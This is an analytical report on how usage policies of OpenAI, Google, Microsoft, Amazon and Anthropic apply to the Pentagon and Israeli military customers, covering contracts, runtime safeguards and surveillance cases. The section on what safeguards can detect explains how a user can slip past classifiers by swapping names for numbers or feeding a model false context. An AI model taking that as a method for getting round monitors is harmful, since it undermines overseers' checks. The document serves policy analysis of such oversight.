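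Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, listing "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also sold the models through its Azure OpenAI service. In June 2023 it made GPT-4 and GPT-3 available to Azure Government customers, including the Pentagon. The Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon office that collects and shares military research, planned to experiment with them, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023). That might not have breached OpenAI's ban even if the ban had applied, since a research office that summarises reports is unlikely to cause physical harm.

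At a Space Force training seminar in October 2023, a Microsoft employee suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems. Commanders use these systems to follow a fight and coordinate artillery and air strikes. Microsoft later called this a potential use and said work on it had not begun, according to The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024).

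Microsoft said that if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract, Microsoft's usage policies would apply. OpenAI said that its own policies prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or injure people, that it had no part in the presentation, and that it had sold nothing to the Pentagon. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI was describing its own customers and the Pentagon was a customer of Microsoft.

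### How the licence left the ban without effect

A usage policy is a contract term, so it binds only those who agree to it. OpenAI licensed its models to Microsoft, Microsoft ran them on its own computers, and the Pentagon bought from Microsoft. OpenAI's ban would have bound the Pentagon only if the licence had required Microsoft to write the ban into its customers' contracts, as AWS does with Anthropic's policy on Bedrock. Microsoft's statement implies that the licence had no such requirement, or none that Microsoft thought covered military customers. Customers' data also stayed inside Microsoft's service, so OpenAI had no direct way to notice a forbidden use, and it had no account to suspend.

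The refusals that OpenAI had trained into its models still worked on Azure. They could stop a request for help with a bomb, but a request to summarise a field report does not show whether the summary is for a soldier. OpenAI could have pressed Microsoft to change the licence, or perhaps held back its next model, but Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. It is also unclear how much OpenAI wanted to enforce the ban. When The Intercept asked in 2023 whether it would enforce the ban as the Pentagon's interest grew, OpenAI would not say.

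In January 2024 OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy but kept a rule against using its service to harm people, which gave developing or using weapons as an example. It said it wanted clearer rules and room for national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer who had worked with OpenAI, thought the new policy put more weight on flexibility and compliance with the law, and pointed out that much military activity is lawful.

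The change brought OpenAI's policy closer to what Microsoft was already selling, but OpenAI still distanced itself from the sales. In September 2024 US Africa Command, which runs American military operations across most of Africa, got approval to buy Azure services directly from Microsoft without considering other suppliers. Its justification listed "OpenAI tools" among the features it considered essential. OpenAI, which was not a party to the sale, replied that it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024).

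The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft at every level of classification before it signed a prototype agreement with OpenAI itself, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) dates the service's approval for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 to September 2024, and its approvals for secret and top secret work to early 2025. Palantir was among the first companies to use the service in Microsoft's classified clouds.

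### The terms OpenAI announced in February 2026

The Pentagon had already demanded "all lawful uses" when it negotiated to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. The agreement of 27 February extended that permission to classified networks. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company nevertheless listed three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. It described four protections:

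- The models run only in a cloud, and OpenAI does not supply copies for devices in the field.
- OpenAI runs a "safety stack", its term for the runtime safeguards and other controls around the model, and can update the classifiers in it.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".
- The contract contains limits on surveillance and weapons.

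The weapons limit is narrower than OpenAI's summary of it. The published wording bars the Pentagon from letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike.

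A Defense Secretary can also rewrite a directive. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. Only part of the published wording clearly supports this. The directive appears with its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing weapons systems, but the sentence about human control has no date.

The surveillance wording changed within days. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with a list of existing laws, but agencies can lawfully buy much personal data from commercial brokers. After protests from customers and staff, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of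 Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

This was an improvement, and perhaps more than Anthropic had been able to get. Amodei told his staff that, near the end of Anthropic's talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept the company's terms if it deleted a phrase about analysing "bulk acquired data". OpenAI's amendment covers much of the same activity, but it forbids only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. Lawyers told the Financial Times that this could allow surveillance the government described as incidental, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. For example, an analyst who searches a huge set of location records to find a foreign agent will also process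 many Americans' movements.

### What running in a cloud rules out

"Edge" devices are computers located where they are used, such as the processor inside a drone. A drone that loses its radio link can keep choosing targets only if the software is on board. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would therefore need a model on an edge device, so a model supplied under a cloud-only agreement could not power one. Keeping the model in a data centre also lets OpenAI run its classifiers alongside it, which it could not do with a copy installed on a drone.

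The argument holds for a weapon that has to work without a connection. It is weaker for a connected one, because a model in a data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates to simpler software on the weapon. Cloud models already do similar work. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Military procedure determines whether a person then reviews each target, wherever the model runs.

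The rule also excludes something that would be hard to do now anyway. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune in May that current large language models were too slow and too big to run inside something like a drone. The restriction should matter more as capable models get smaller.

But it does not cover everything OpenAI makes. In June 2026 AWS obtained approval to offer both OpenAI's main GPT models and GPT OSS for IL4 and IL5 work, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). GPT OSS is a family of open-weight models, which anyone can retrain and run on their own hardware without OpenAI's safeguards. These models are less capable than OpenAI's best, but they may be good enough for some military tasks.

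Mass surveillance doesn't require edge devices, because it consists largely of searching and combining big collections of records, which is ordinary data-centre work. OpenAI therefore has to rely on its other protections against mass surveillance.

### What the safeguards can detect

Amodei attacked those protections in the memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked on 4 March. He judged safeguards of this kind "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model lacks information about whether a person will review its answer before anyone fires a weapon, whether the records it is given describe Americans or foreigners, and whether the people in them consented to the collection. He also argued that a user can often get past a refusal just by giving the model false information about the data.

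A classifier could flag an analyst's request for a list of everyone who attended a protest in Chicago and where they slept that night. But if the analyst first replaces the names with numbers and the map coordinates with grid squares, the same request looks like a routine task of matching two tables. Detection is harder still because the contract distinguishes deliberate surveillance of Americans from incidental surveillance. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need to know why the analyst ran the search, and the prompt may not contain the reason.

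OpenAI argues that several imperfect layers of protection work better than one. It said other laboratories had reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which made its own agreement more enforceable. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, in which Claude Gov's monitor could score prompts but not block them. A classifier that OpenAI can update is more useful than one whose output nobody outside the Pentagon reads. Cleared staff could also provide some context that software lacks, since an engineer who sits with a unit may learn what a search is for.

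Amodei was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the government's business, and he later apologised, according to Fortune (2026). His technical argument is still sound and applies to Claude as much as to GPT, though the 80% figure is only a guess. Safeguards of this kind should work reasonably well against requests that look dangerous in themselves, such as work on a biological weapon. They work worst against surveillance and autonomous targeting, the uses the two companies argued about.

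### Who controls the safeguards

On the day of the deal, Altman told staff that the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force a model to do a task it refused, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI wrote that it kept "full discretion" over these safeguards. But Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national security policy, said the following week that the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". The technical details were meant to be settled during a three-month implementation period.

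The contract doesn't resolve the matter, because the government has withheld the relevant parts. The Intercept obtained a version dated 27 February through a freedom of information lawsuit, but the government had redacted the entire "System Oversight" section. A readable clause confirms that OpenAI will place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, to help staff install and use the system. That job is different from checking how the military uses it, and an engineer with a clearance can't freely report secret operations to colleagues without one.

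The same lawsuit produced evidence that the Pentagon wanted weaker refusals. One document would have required OpenAI to deliver "mission models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. The February contract has a section with the same heading, but its text is redacted too.

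OpenAI's denial is specific, and the Pentagon has said that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. The document does establish that the Pentagon made the request. Some of what it wanted may have been harmless, such as a model more willing to work with classified files, as Claude Gov is. But even a supplier with full discretion over its safeguards has to negotiate them with a customer that wants fewer refusals.

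Selling through AWS may also affect OpenAI's control over its safeguards. On 17 March OpenAI announced that it would sell its models through AWS to defence and other government agencies, for classified and unclassified work. Reuters reported that this contract enabled OpenAI to support the Pentagon deal. According to *OpenAI signs deal to sell AI models* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, OpenAI could use a rival of Microsoft for national security customers because OpenAI and Microsoft had changed their agreement the previous autumn.

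On Bedrock, AWS normally runs models in AWS accounts that the models' developers can't access. OpenAI published its account before the AWS announcement and did not explain how its staff would run classifiers on another company's classified computers. If AWS's usual arrangement applies there, AWS would operate the safeguards that OpenAI designs. Even an updated classifier would need approval before it could be brought onto an air-gapped network.

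According to Amodei's memo, Palantir had offered both laboratories a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei thought the classifier's real purpose was to placate the laboratories' employees. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans said the company was not working with Palantir on Pentagon business.

### What happens after a breach

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, as with any other contract. It would first have to learn of the breach, possibly through a classifier alert or a cleared employee, which is more than Anthropic had. The Pentagon could still dispute whether the surveillance was deliberate or whether its own policy required human control in that case. The published wording does not specify who would decide such a dispute.

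Altman also told staff in early March that they could not make operational decisions. The Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its views on whether a military action was a good idea, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. An employee who noticed a possible breach could therefore raise it, and OpenAI could threaten to leave, but nobody at the company could veto the operation.

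Termination would be drastic because it would take the model away from every unit using it, including those that had done nothing wrong. The Pentagon had also just shown with Anthropic how it might treat a supplier that wouldn't accept its terms. OpenAI is in one respect more exposed than Anthropic. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of being able to interfere with Claude during an operation, and the trial court found that it couldn't. OpenAI openly claims the power to run and update classifiers around a working model. Under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a supplier can be a supply chain risk without bad intent, so the Pentagon could cite that power if its relationship with OpenAI worsened. The Pentagon accepted the arrangement, which suggests either that it trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic or that the power is smaller in practice than it sounds.

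### Terms for the other suppliers

Google followed at the end of April. Its contract permits "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over lawful operational decisions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. Google must also adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The contract describes mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons as unintended uses, and adds that the system "should not be used for" either one unless people oversee and control it appropriately. That condition seems to apply to both uses, so the contract might allow mass surveillance under human oversight.

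Legal experts quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, thought Google's limits imposed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI saw a contractual guarantee against some kinds of surveillance in OpenAI's wording but none in Google's. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

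On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on networks classified secret and above, though some were still finalising the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had absorbed Elon Musk's laboratory xAI) and Reflection (a start-up that had not yet released a model).

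| Supplier | Permitted use | Known limits on surveillance and weapons | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | OpenAI claims full discretion |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | A statement that the system "should not be used for" either without appropriate human oversight | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
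| xAI (SpaceX) | All lawful use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia | Similar to the above, according to Nolan | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Oracle, Reflection | "Lawful operational use", in the Pentagon's announcement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

*Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*, published by Emirates 24/7, reports that one of the eight companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI documents it received, but it was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks, which could include one. In July Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether he had offered any of the companies narrower terms than he had offered Anthropic.

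The cloud companies' agreements matter because AWS and Microsoft, which mostly host models made by others, have reportedly promised to allow the Pentagon every lawful use. If a laboratory asks one of them to block a lawful use that the laboratory forbids, the reseller faces the same conflict as an integrator under the Pentagon's any-lawful-use policy, unless its agreement makes an exception for the laboratory's rules.

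### Substitution between suppliers

Suppose OpenAI's classifier blocks an analyst from sorting Americans' location records, which the Pentagon's lawyers consider legal. If Gemini is available on the same network, the analyst can try that, and if Gemini refuses too, the Pentagon can ask Google to adjust the filter. The Pentagon could also use an open-weight model without any company's permission. OpenAI's restriction would then change which model did the work without preventing it.

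Something similar happened in 2018, before language models became useful to the military, when Google gave up its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after employees protested. The project continued, and by 2026 it was a Palantir product that included Claude. Google's withdrawal kept its staff out of the project for some years but had no lasting effect on whether the Pentagon got the technology. When nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the new classified contract this spring, Google could also point out that its competitors had already accepted similar terms.

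The Pentagon wants this flexibility. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in May that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible" and that the new agreements gave the department "diversity of supply". Using several suppliers is sensible, since one can fail or fall behind for reasons unrelated to ethics, but it can also put pressure on them. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

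A supplier is harder to replace when its model is clearly better. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). That hope has some support, because the Pentagon kept using Claude during the war with Iran, and the National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos, after the government had tried to ban both models. Switching also takes time when contractors have built a model into their software. But a lead in quality can disappear with a competitor's next release.

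Having several suppliers may even protect a laboratory that refuses to cooperate. A government with five adequate models can do without one, but if it has only one, it has a strong reason to force the maker to comply, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon's other options did not save Anthropic from the designation, though it had fewer of them on its classified networks in February than by May.

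Restrictions would hold better if every supplier imposed the same ones. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to all laboratories. Both OpenAI and Google say they oppose mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control, but the contracts they signed within about two months of each other had restrictions of different strength. A statute would apply whichever model the Pentagon chose. One proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would guarantee a human operator at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's decision. Congress was still far from passing any such limits when Google signed its contract, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

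## Israeli military cloud contracts: Microsoft's suspension of service and Project Nimbus

The Pentagon asked its suppliers to accept every lawful use in advance. Israel had reportedly secured stronger terms in 2021 through Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that forbids Google and Amazon to restrict how the government uses their services. Microsoft, which is not part of that contract, cut off some of the Israeli military's cloud and AI services in September 2025 over the surveillance of Palestinians.

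Most of the evidence in both cases concerns stored data and AI services such as translation and face recognition, but some reports involve frontier laboratories' models. In early 2025 the Associated Press and The Guardian reported that the Israeli military used OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, through Azure. The Intercept has reported on an Israeli arms maker's access to Claude through AWS. A contract that stops AWS from suspending a storage account could also stop it from suspending an account that uses Claude.

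### Unit 8200's call archive on Azure

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian published an investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of mobile phone calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Israel had long intercepted Palestinian calls, but the new system, which started in 2022, could keep far more of them for longer. Officers could go back and listen to calls by people who were not under suspicion at the time.

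The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli military intelligence, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*. Three sources from Unit 8200 told them that the archive had helped the military prepare deadly airstrikes. *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* (Abraham, 2025) reported that Microsoft had built a customised version of its platform for the unit. Microsoft said that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store. That is possible even if the rest of the reporting is right, since engineers can build a secure area for a customer without learning what goes into it.

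### The review that missed the archive

Less than three months earlier, on 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in the Gaza conflict, or that the Israel Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. Those terms require customers to keep AI under human oversight and prohibit uses that unlawfully harm people. Microsoft had investigated after news reports that the Israeli military was using its technology in Gaza. It interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to help.

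Microsoft admitted that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies support. Neither limit explains why it missed the call archive, which was in one of Microsoft's own data centres in the Netherlands.

A likelier explanation is that Microsoft doesn't read its customers' files in this kind of investigation, so it had to rely on what its employees wrote down and were willing to tell it. After the August report, senior executives worried that staff in Israel had concealed key details of the military work, according to The Guardian. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that the later inquiry examined whether staff in Tel Aviv felt torn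 between the company and the military after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. The first review may also have been too narrow, because it concentrated on targeting and harm, and storing a recording doesn't obviously count as either.

Microsoft had a closer view of the emergency support it gave the Israeli government in the weeks after 7 October to help rescue hostages. It could approve some requests and refuse others, as it did, because the help went beyond the normal contract and the government had to ask for it. An ordinary Azure customer doesn't have to explain each new use.

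### Evidence from Microsoft's own records

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August and gave it to the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. The review used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and nobody involved opened the ministry's files. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that these records supported "elements" of the newspaper's account. He cited the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

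Records like these can show that a customer pays for an enormous amount of storage in a particular country. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to JTA, far more than ordinary office files would need. But no one can tell from a bill whether the stored data is phone calls or drone footage. The newspaper's sources could tell what it was, and Smith acknowledged that they had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft could then check whether its own records were consistent with their account.

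Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. It then gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. This is a workable way to enforce a rule without reading a customer's data. The company acts on strong circumstantial evidence, and an innocent customer can clear itself by disclosing what it was doing. But an innocent customer with real secrets might prefer to lose the service.

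Press accounts stated the finding more firmly than Microsoft did. SecurityWeek reported that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, whereas Smith wrote only that the evidence supported parts of the reporting. The role of AI is especially unclear. Neither Smith's memo nor the final summary names the AI services that Microsoft disabled or mentions OpenAI's models. Language translation is the only AI service that Microsoft names among those it sells to the ministry. It would be useful for a large archive of calls, but Microsoft has not linked the two.

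The suspension was also narrow. According to a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it covered "a small subset of services to only one unit" and left most of the military's contract intact. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and in June 2026 it was still supplying the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation.

### Where the recordings went

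Unit 8200 moved the archive of recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, weeks before Microsoft disabled the services. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. According to CBS News, neither the Israeli military nor Amazon had replied to the newspaper's questions about this. Microsoft later repeated the report of a planned move to a competing cloud, without naming Amazon. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the recordings arrived there.

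The suspension therefore ended Microsoft's part in the project, though the unit kept its archive. Microsoft could have frozen the account on the day of the report, but that would have locked a defence ministry out of its own data during a war on the basis of a newspaper article. Announcing a review was fairer, and it also gave the unit time to move its data. The transfer should have been easy to notice. If all 8,000 terabytes left within a week, it averaged more than 100 gigabits a second, and a cloud company can measure traffic without opening any files.

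### Microsoft's changes in 2026

Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and Microsoft promised improvements in five areas:

- It will strengthen its checks on national security work before it signs a contract.
- It will look again at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
- It will periodically review how its rules apply when a project or the political situation changes.
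- It will give employees clearer guidance on acceptable use and on when to raise a question with their superiors.
- It has added a channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report suspected misuse anonymously.

The measure on clearances addresses the problem that a clearance can forbid staff to tell headquarters what they know. OpenAI's cleared engineers at the Pentagon may face the same problem. Microsoft says it will keep obeying clearance laws, so the most it can do is make sure its staff know what they may report, and perhaps decline projects that nobody outside the cleared group can supervise.

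The month before, Microsoft had announced that the head of its Israeli business would leave. Davies and Abraham cited local reports that the departure followed a controversy over breaches of the company's code of ethics, and that several other managers had left too. Microsoft's summary does not mention the departures. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticised that omission and pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the military data.

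The second criticism is harder for Microsoft to answer. If it opened one customer's files because of a press report, every bank and hospital on Azure would have reason to worry about its own. But without reading the files, Microsoft can't establish how many people the archive covered or what the AI services did with the data, though a regulator might be able to. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission that Microsoft's processing of the data "facilitated war crimes", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. The commission has jurisdiction because Microsoft's European headquarters are in Ireland.

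### What the Nimbus contract reportedly forbids

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract to move data from Israel's government agencies, security services and military onto Google's and Amazon's clouds. It runs for an initial seven years. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republication of the +972 account, describes two unusual demands.

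First, Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even when a use breaks their terms of service. If they suspended service, Israel could sue for breach of contract and they would owe heavy financial penalties. The ban applies even if a company later changes its policies. According to the Finance Ministry's analysis, the government may "make use of any service" as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. It may also store or generate "any content data they wish".

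Israeli officials wanted this protection because they worried that a foreign court might order a company to cut off service, or that employees and shareholders would persuade it to stop selling to Israel. One document describes the danger that a supplier might "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage". A government memo written some months after the signing noted with approval that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their terms of service to the contract.

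The reported Nimbus terms go further than the US purchasing rule that makes a supplier keep working during a dispute. That rule still lets the supplier claim for a breach, whereas under the Nimbus terms the supplier would itself be in breach if it enforced its policy. The permission in the Nimbus terms most resembles the Pentagon's any-lawful-use term, with Israeli law as the limit.

### Secret warnings about foreign legal orders

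The second demand concerns orders from foreign courts and police to hand over Israel's data. A US law of 2018, the CLOUD Act, lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when it is stored abroad. Such orders often forbid the company to tell the customer. The contract reportedly requires Google and Amazon to warn Israel anyway, by paying it a small sum as "special compensation" within 24 hours of handing over the information. The amount indicates which country asked:

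- For the United States, whose dialling code is +1, the company pays 1,000 shekels.
- For Italy, whose code is +39, it pays 3,900 shekels.
- If the order prevents it from revealing even the country, it pays 100,000 shekels, or about $30,000.

Former US prosecutors and other legal experts told the reporters that the payments might breach the secrecy of a US order. Some thought the scheme was a clever way to comply with the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. The Israeli officials had themselves written that their demands "might collide" with US law and that a company might have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law.

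A term like this weakens one of the few outside checks on a government's use of cloud services. A prosecutor investigating whether a military unit is misusing stored data needs the evidence preserved, but a customer that is warned can move or delete whatever the order did not capture. There is no public evidence that either company has ever made such a payment.

### How the companies and the Finance Ministry responded

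Google called the implication that it was involved in illegal activity "false" and denied that it would evade its legal obligations. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around the confidentiality of binding orders. Neither company answered when asked whether it had used the code. A spokesperson for Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that Israel compels companies to break the law "baseless", but said that "stringent contractual obligations" bound both companies and that the terms were confidential.

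None of these answers denies the ban on suspension. Google declined to say which Israeli demands it had accepted, and said its position on the terms of service and acceptable use policy governing Nimbus had not changed. Google had often said that Israeli ministries agree to follow those policies. This may be literally true if it refers to the "adjusted" policies that Google and Israel had agreed on for Nimbus, as The Intercept reported in 2024. The Intercept also cited an email in which a Google lawyer warned that winning the deal would mean accepting a "non negotiable contract". The evidence for the ban is therefore fairly strong. The details are less certain, since some come from the Finance Ministry's analysis, and a customer's lawyers may read a contract more favorably to their client than a judge would.

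*Google and Amazon* (2026), by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), cites reporting that Google's lawyers and policy staff warned that the company's cloud services could be linked to human rights abuses. After Microsoft suspended service, EFF wrote to Google and Amazon again to ask how they were keeping their human rights promises. According to EFF, Google sent no substantive reply and Amazon didn't acknowledge the letter.

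### AI services on the Nimbus suppliers' clouds

An earlier investigation by +972 and Local Call found that the Israeli military used Amazon's cloud mainly to store surveillance information and bought AI tools from Google and Microsoft, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Investigation confirms IDF uses AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure*. The military stored billions of audio files there and, on rare occasions, used them to confirm airstrikes.

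A new investigation in November 2026 reported that the Israeli military had also used an Amazon AI service, Rekognition. In early 2024 a military department known as Rolling Stone reportedly uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv for a face recognition project using Rekognition. Early in the war the military reportedly used the service to look for hostages and for people it suspected of terrorism, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* cautions that the leaked documents do not establish how accurate a match had to be, whether a person checked it, or whether it led to any particular arrest.

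AWS said it had no "visibility" into the work customers run in its cloud, and the military declined to comment on its contracts. But the department had reportedly notified Amazon of the upload. If so, someone at the company knew of the project without having to see inside it. AWS also partly chooses how much it can see by how it runs each service. On Bedrock, it stores prompts to the strongest Claude models and checks them for abuse, so it could know more about a customer's use of a frontier model than it says it knows about its use of Rekognition.

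Quds News Network, summarising The Intercept's reporting, wrote that Rafael, an Israeli arms maker, used Bedrock to access several generative AI tools, including Claude. Anthropic forbids the use of its models to design or develop weapons. The account does not establish that Rafael used Claude for that, and the company could have used it for ordinary office work.

Rafael's purchases might still come under Nimbus. The project required Israel's leading arms makers to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon, as Biddle (2024) reported in *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon*. If the ban on suspension covers those purchases and extends to other companies' models, AWS would owe Israel penalties for enforcing the usage policy that Anthropic makes a condition of selling Claude on Bedrock. If Anthropic learned of this conflict, it could respond by withholding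 its next model.

### Why Microsoft could suspend and its rivals reportedly can't

The biggest difference is the contract. Microsoft has what it calls a "standard commercial relationship" with the ministry, so it could enforce its ordinary terms. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that right before any dispute arose, and their willingness to do so reportedly helped them win Nimbus over Microsoft. A customer that expects objections to its conduct can thus choose the suppliers least able to act on them, and a cloud company that insists on keeping its power to suspend service may lose the customers for whom that power would matter.

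Control of the servers matters less than one might expect. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all run their own data centres, so Google or Amazon could presumably still switch a service off if it were willing to pay the penalties and fight the resulting lawsuit. The location of the servers makes some difference. Unit 8200's recordings were in the Netherlands, where European regulators and protesters could put pressure on Microsoft, while Google and Amazon built data centres for Nimbus in Israel. US authorities can still use the CLOUD Act to demand data that American companies hold there, which may be why Israel wanted the warnings.

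In both cases, outsiders discovered the use. The archive had been running for about three years before anyone outside the project stopped it, and Microsoft's own review had missed it. Journalists discovered the use because people in the company and the military leaked information, which no cloud company can plan on. Microsoft's new reporting channel is an attempt to get the same information from employees first. Publicity gave Microsoft the evidence it needed to use a power it already had, and led staff and shareholders to press for its use. Publicity also adds to the pressure on Google and Amazon, but it gives them no contractual right to act, and Israel wrote the terms with that kind of pressure in mind.

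Moving to a rival was easy for the Israeli military because any cloud can store the same recordings, and it already had an Amazon account. Several companies also sell translation and face recognition. Applications built around one frontier model are harder to move, as the Pentagon found with Claude, so suspending access to such a model should disrupt a customer's work more than closing a storage account.

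Governments can also respond by depending less on foreign suppliers. In November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned of the risks of relying on foreign AI companies and argued for independent data centres, The Jerusalem Post reported. If a military ran its software on its own servers, the supplier could not see how the software was used, which is the first of the blind spots Microsoft described in May 2025.

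## Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies and the cloud route around it

Excluding a whole class of customers is harder than disabling services for one known customer, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military, because the seller has to work out who belongs to the class. In September 2025, Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude anywhere in the world. Some kept getting access, partly through cloud platforms, and in 2026 Anthropic accused four Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale.

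### The ownership rule

Anthropic's older restrictions depended on where a customer used Claude. In its terms for Google's marketplace, Anthropic (2024) allowed use only in the countries and regions it supported, which did not include China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could comply as long as it used Claude there.

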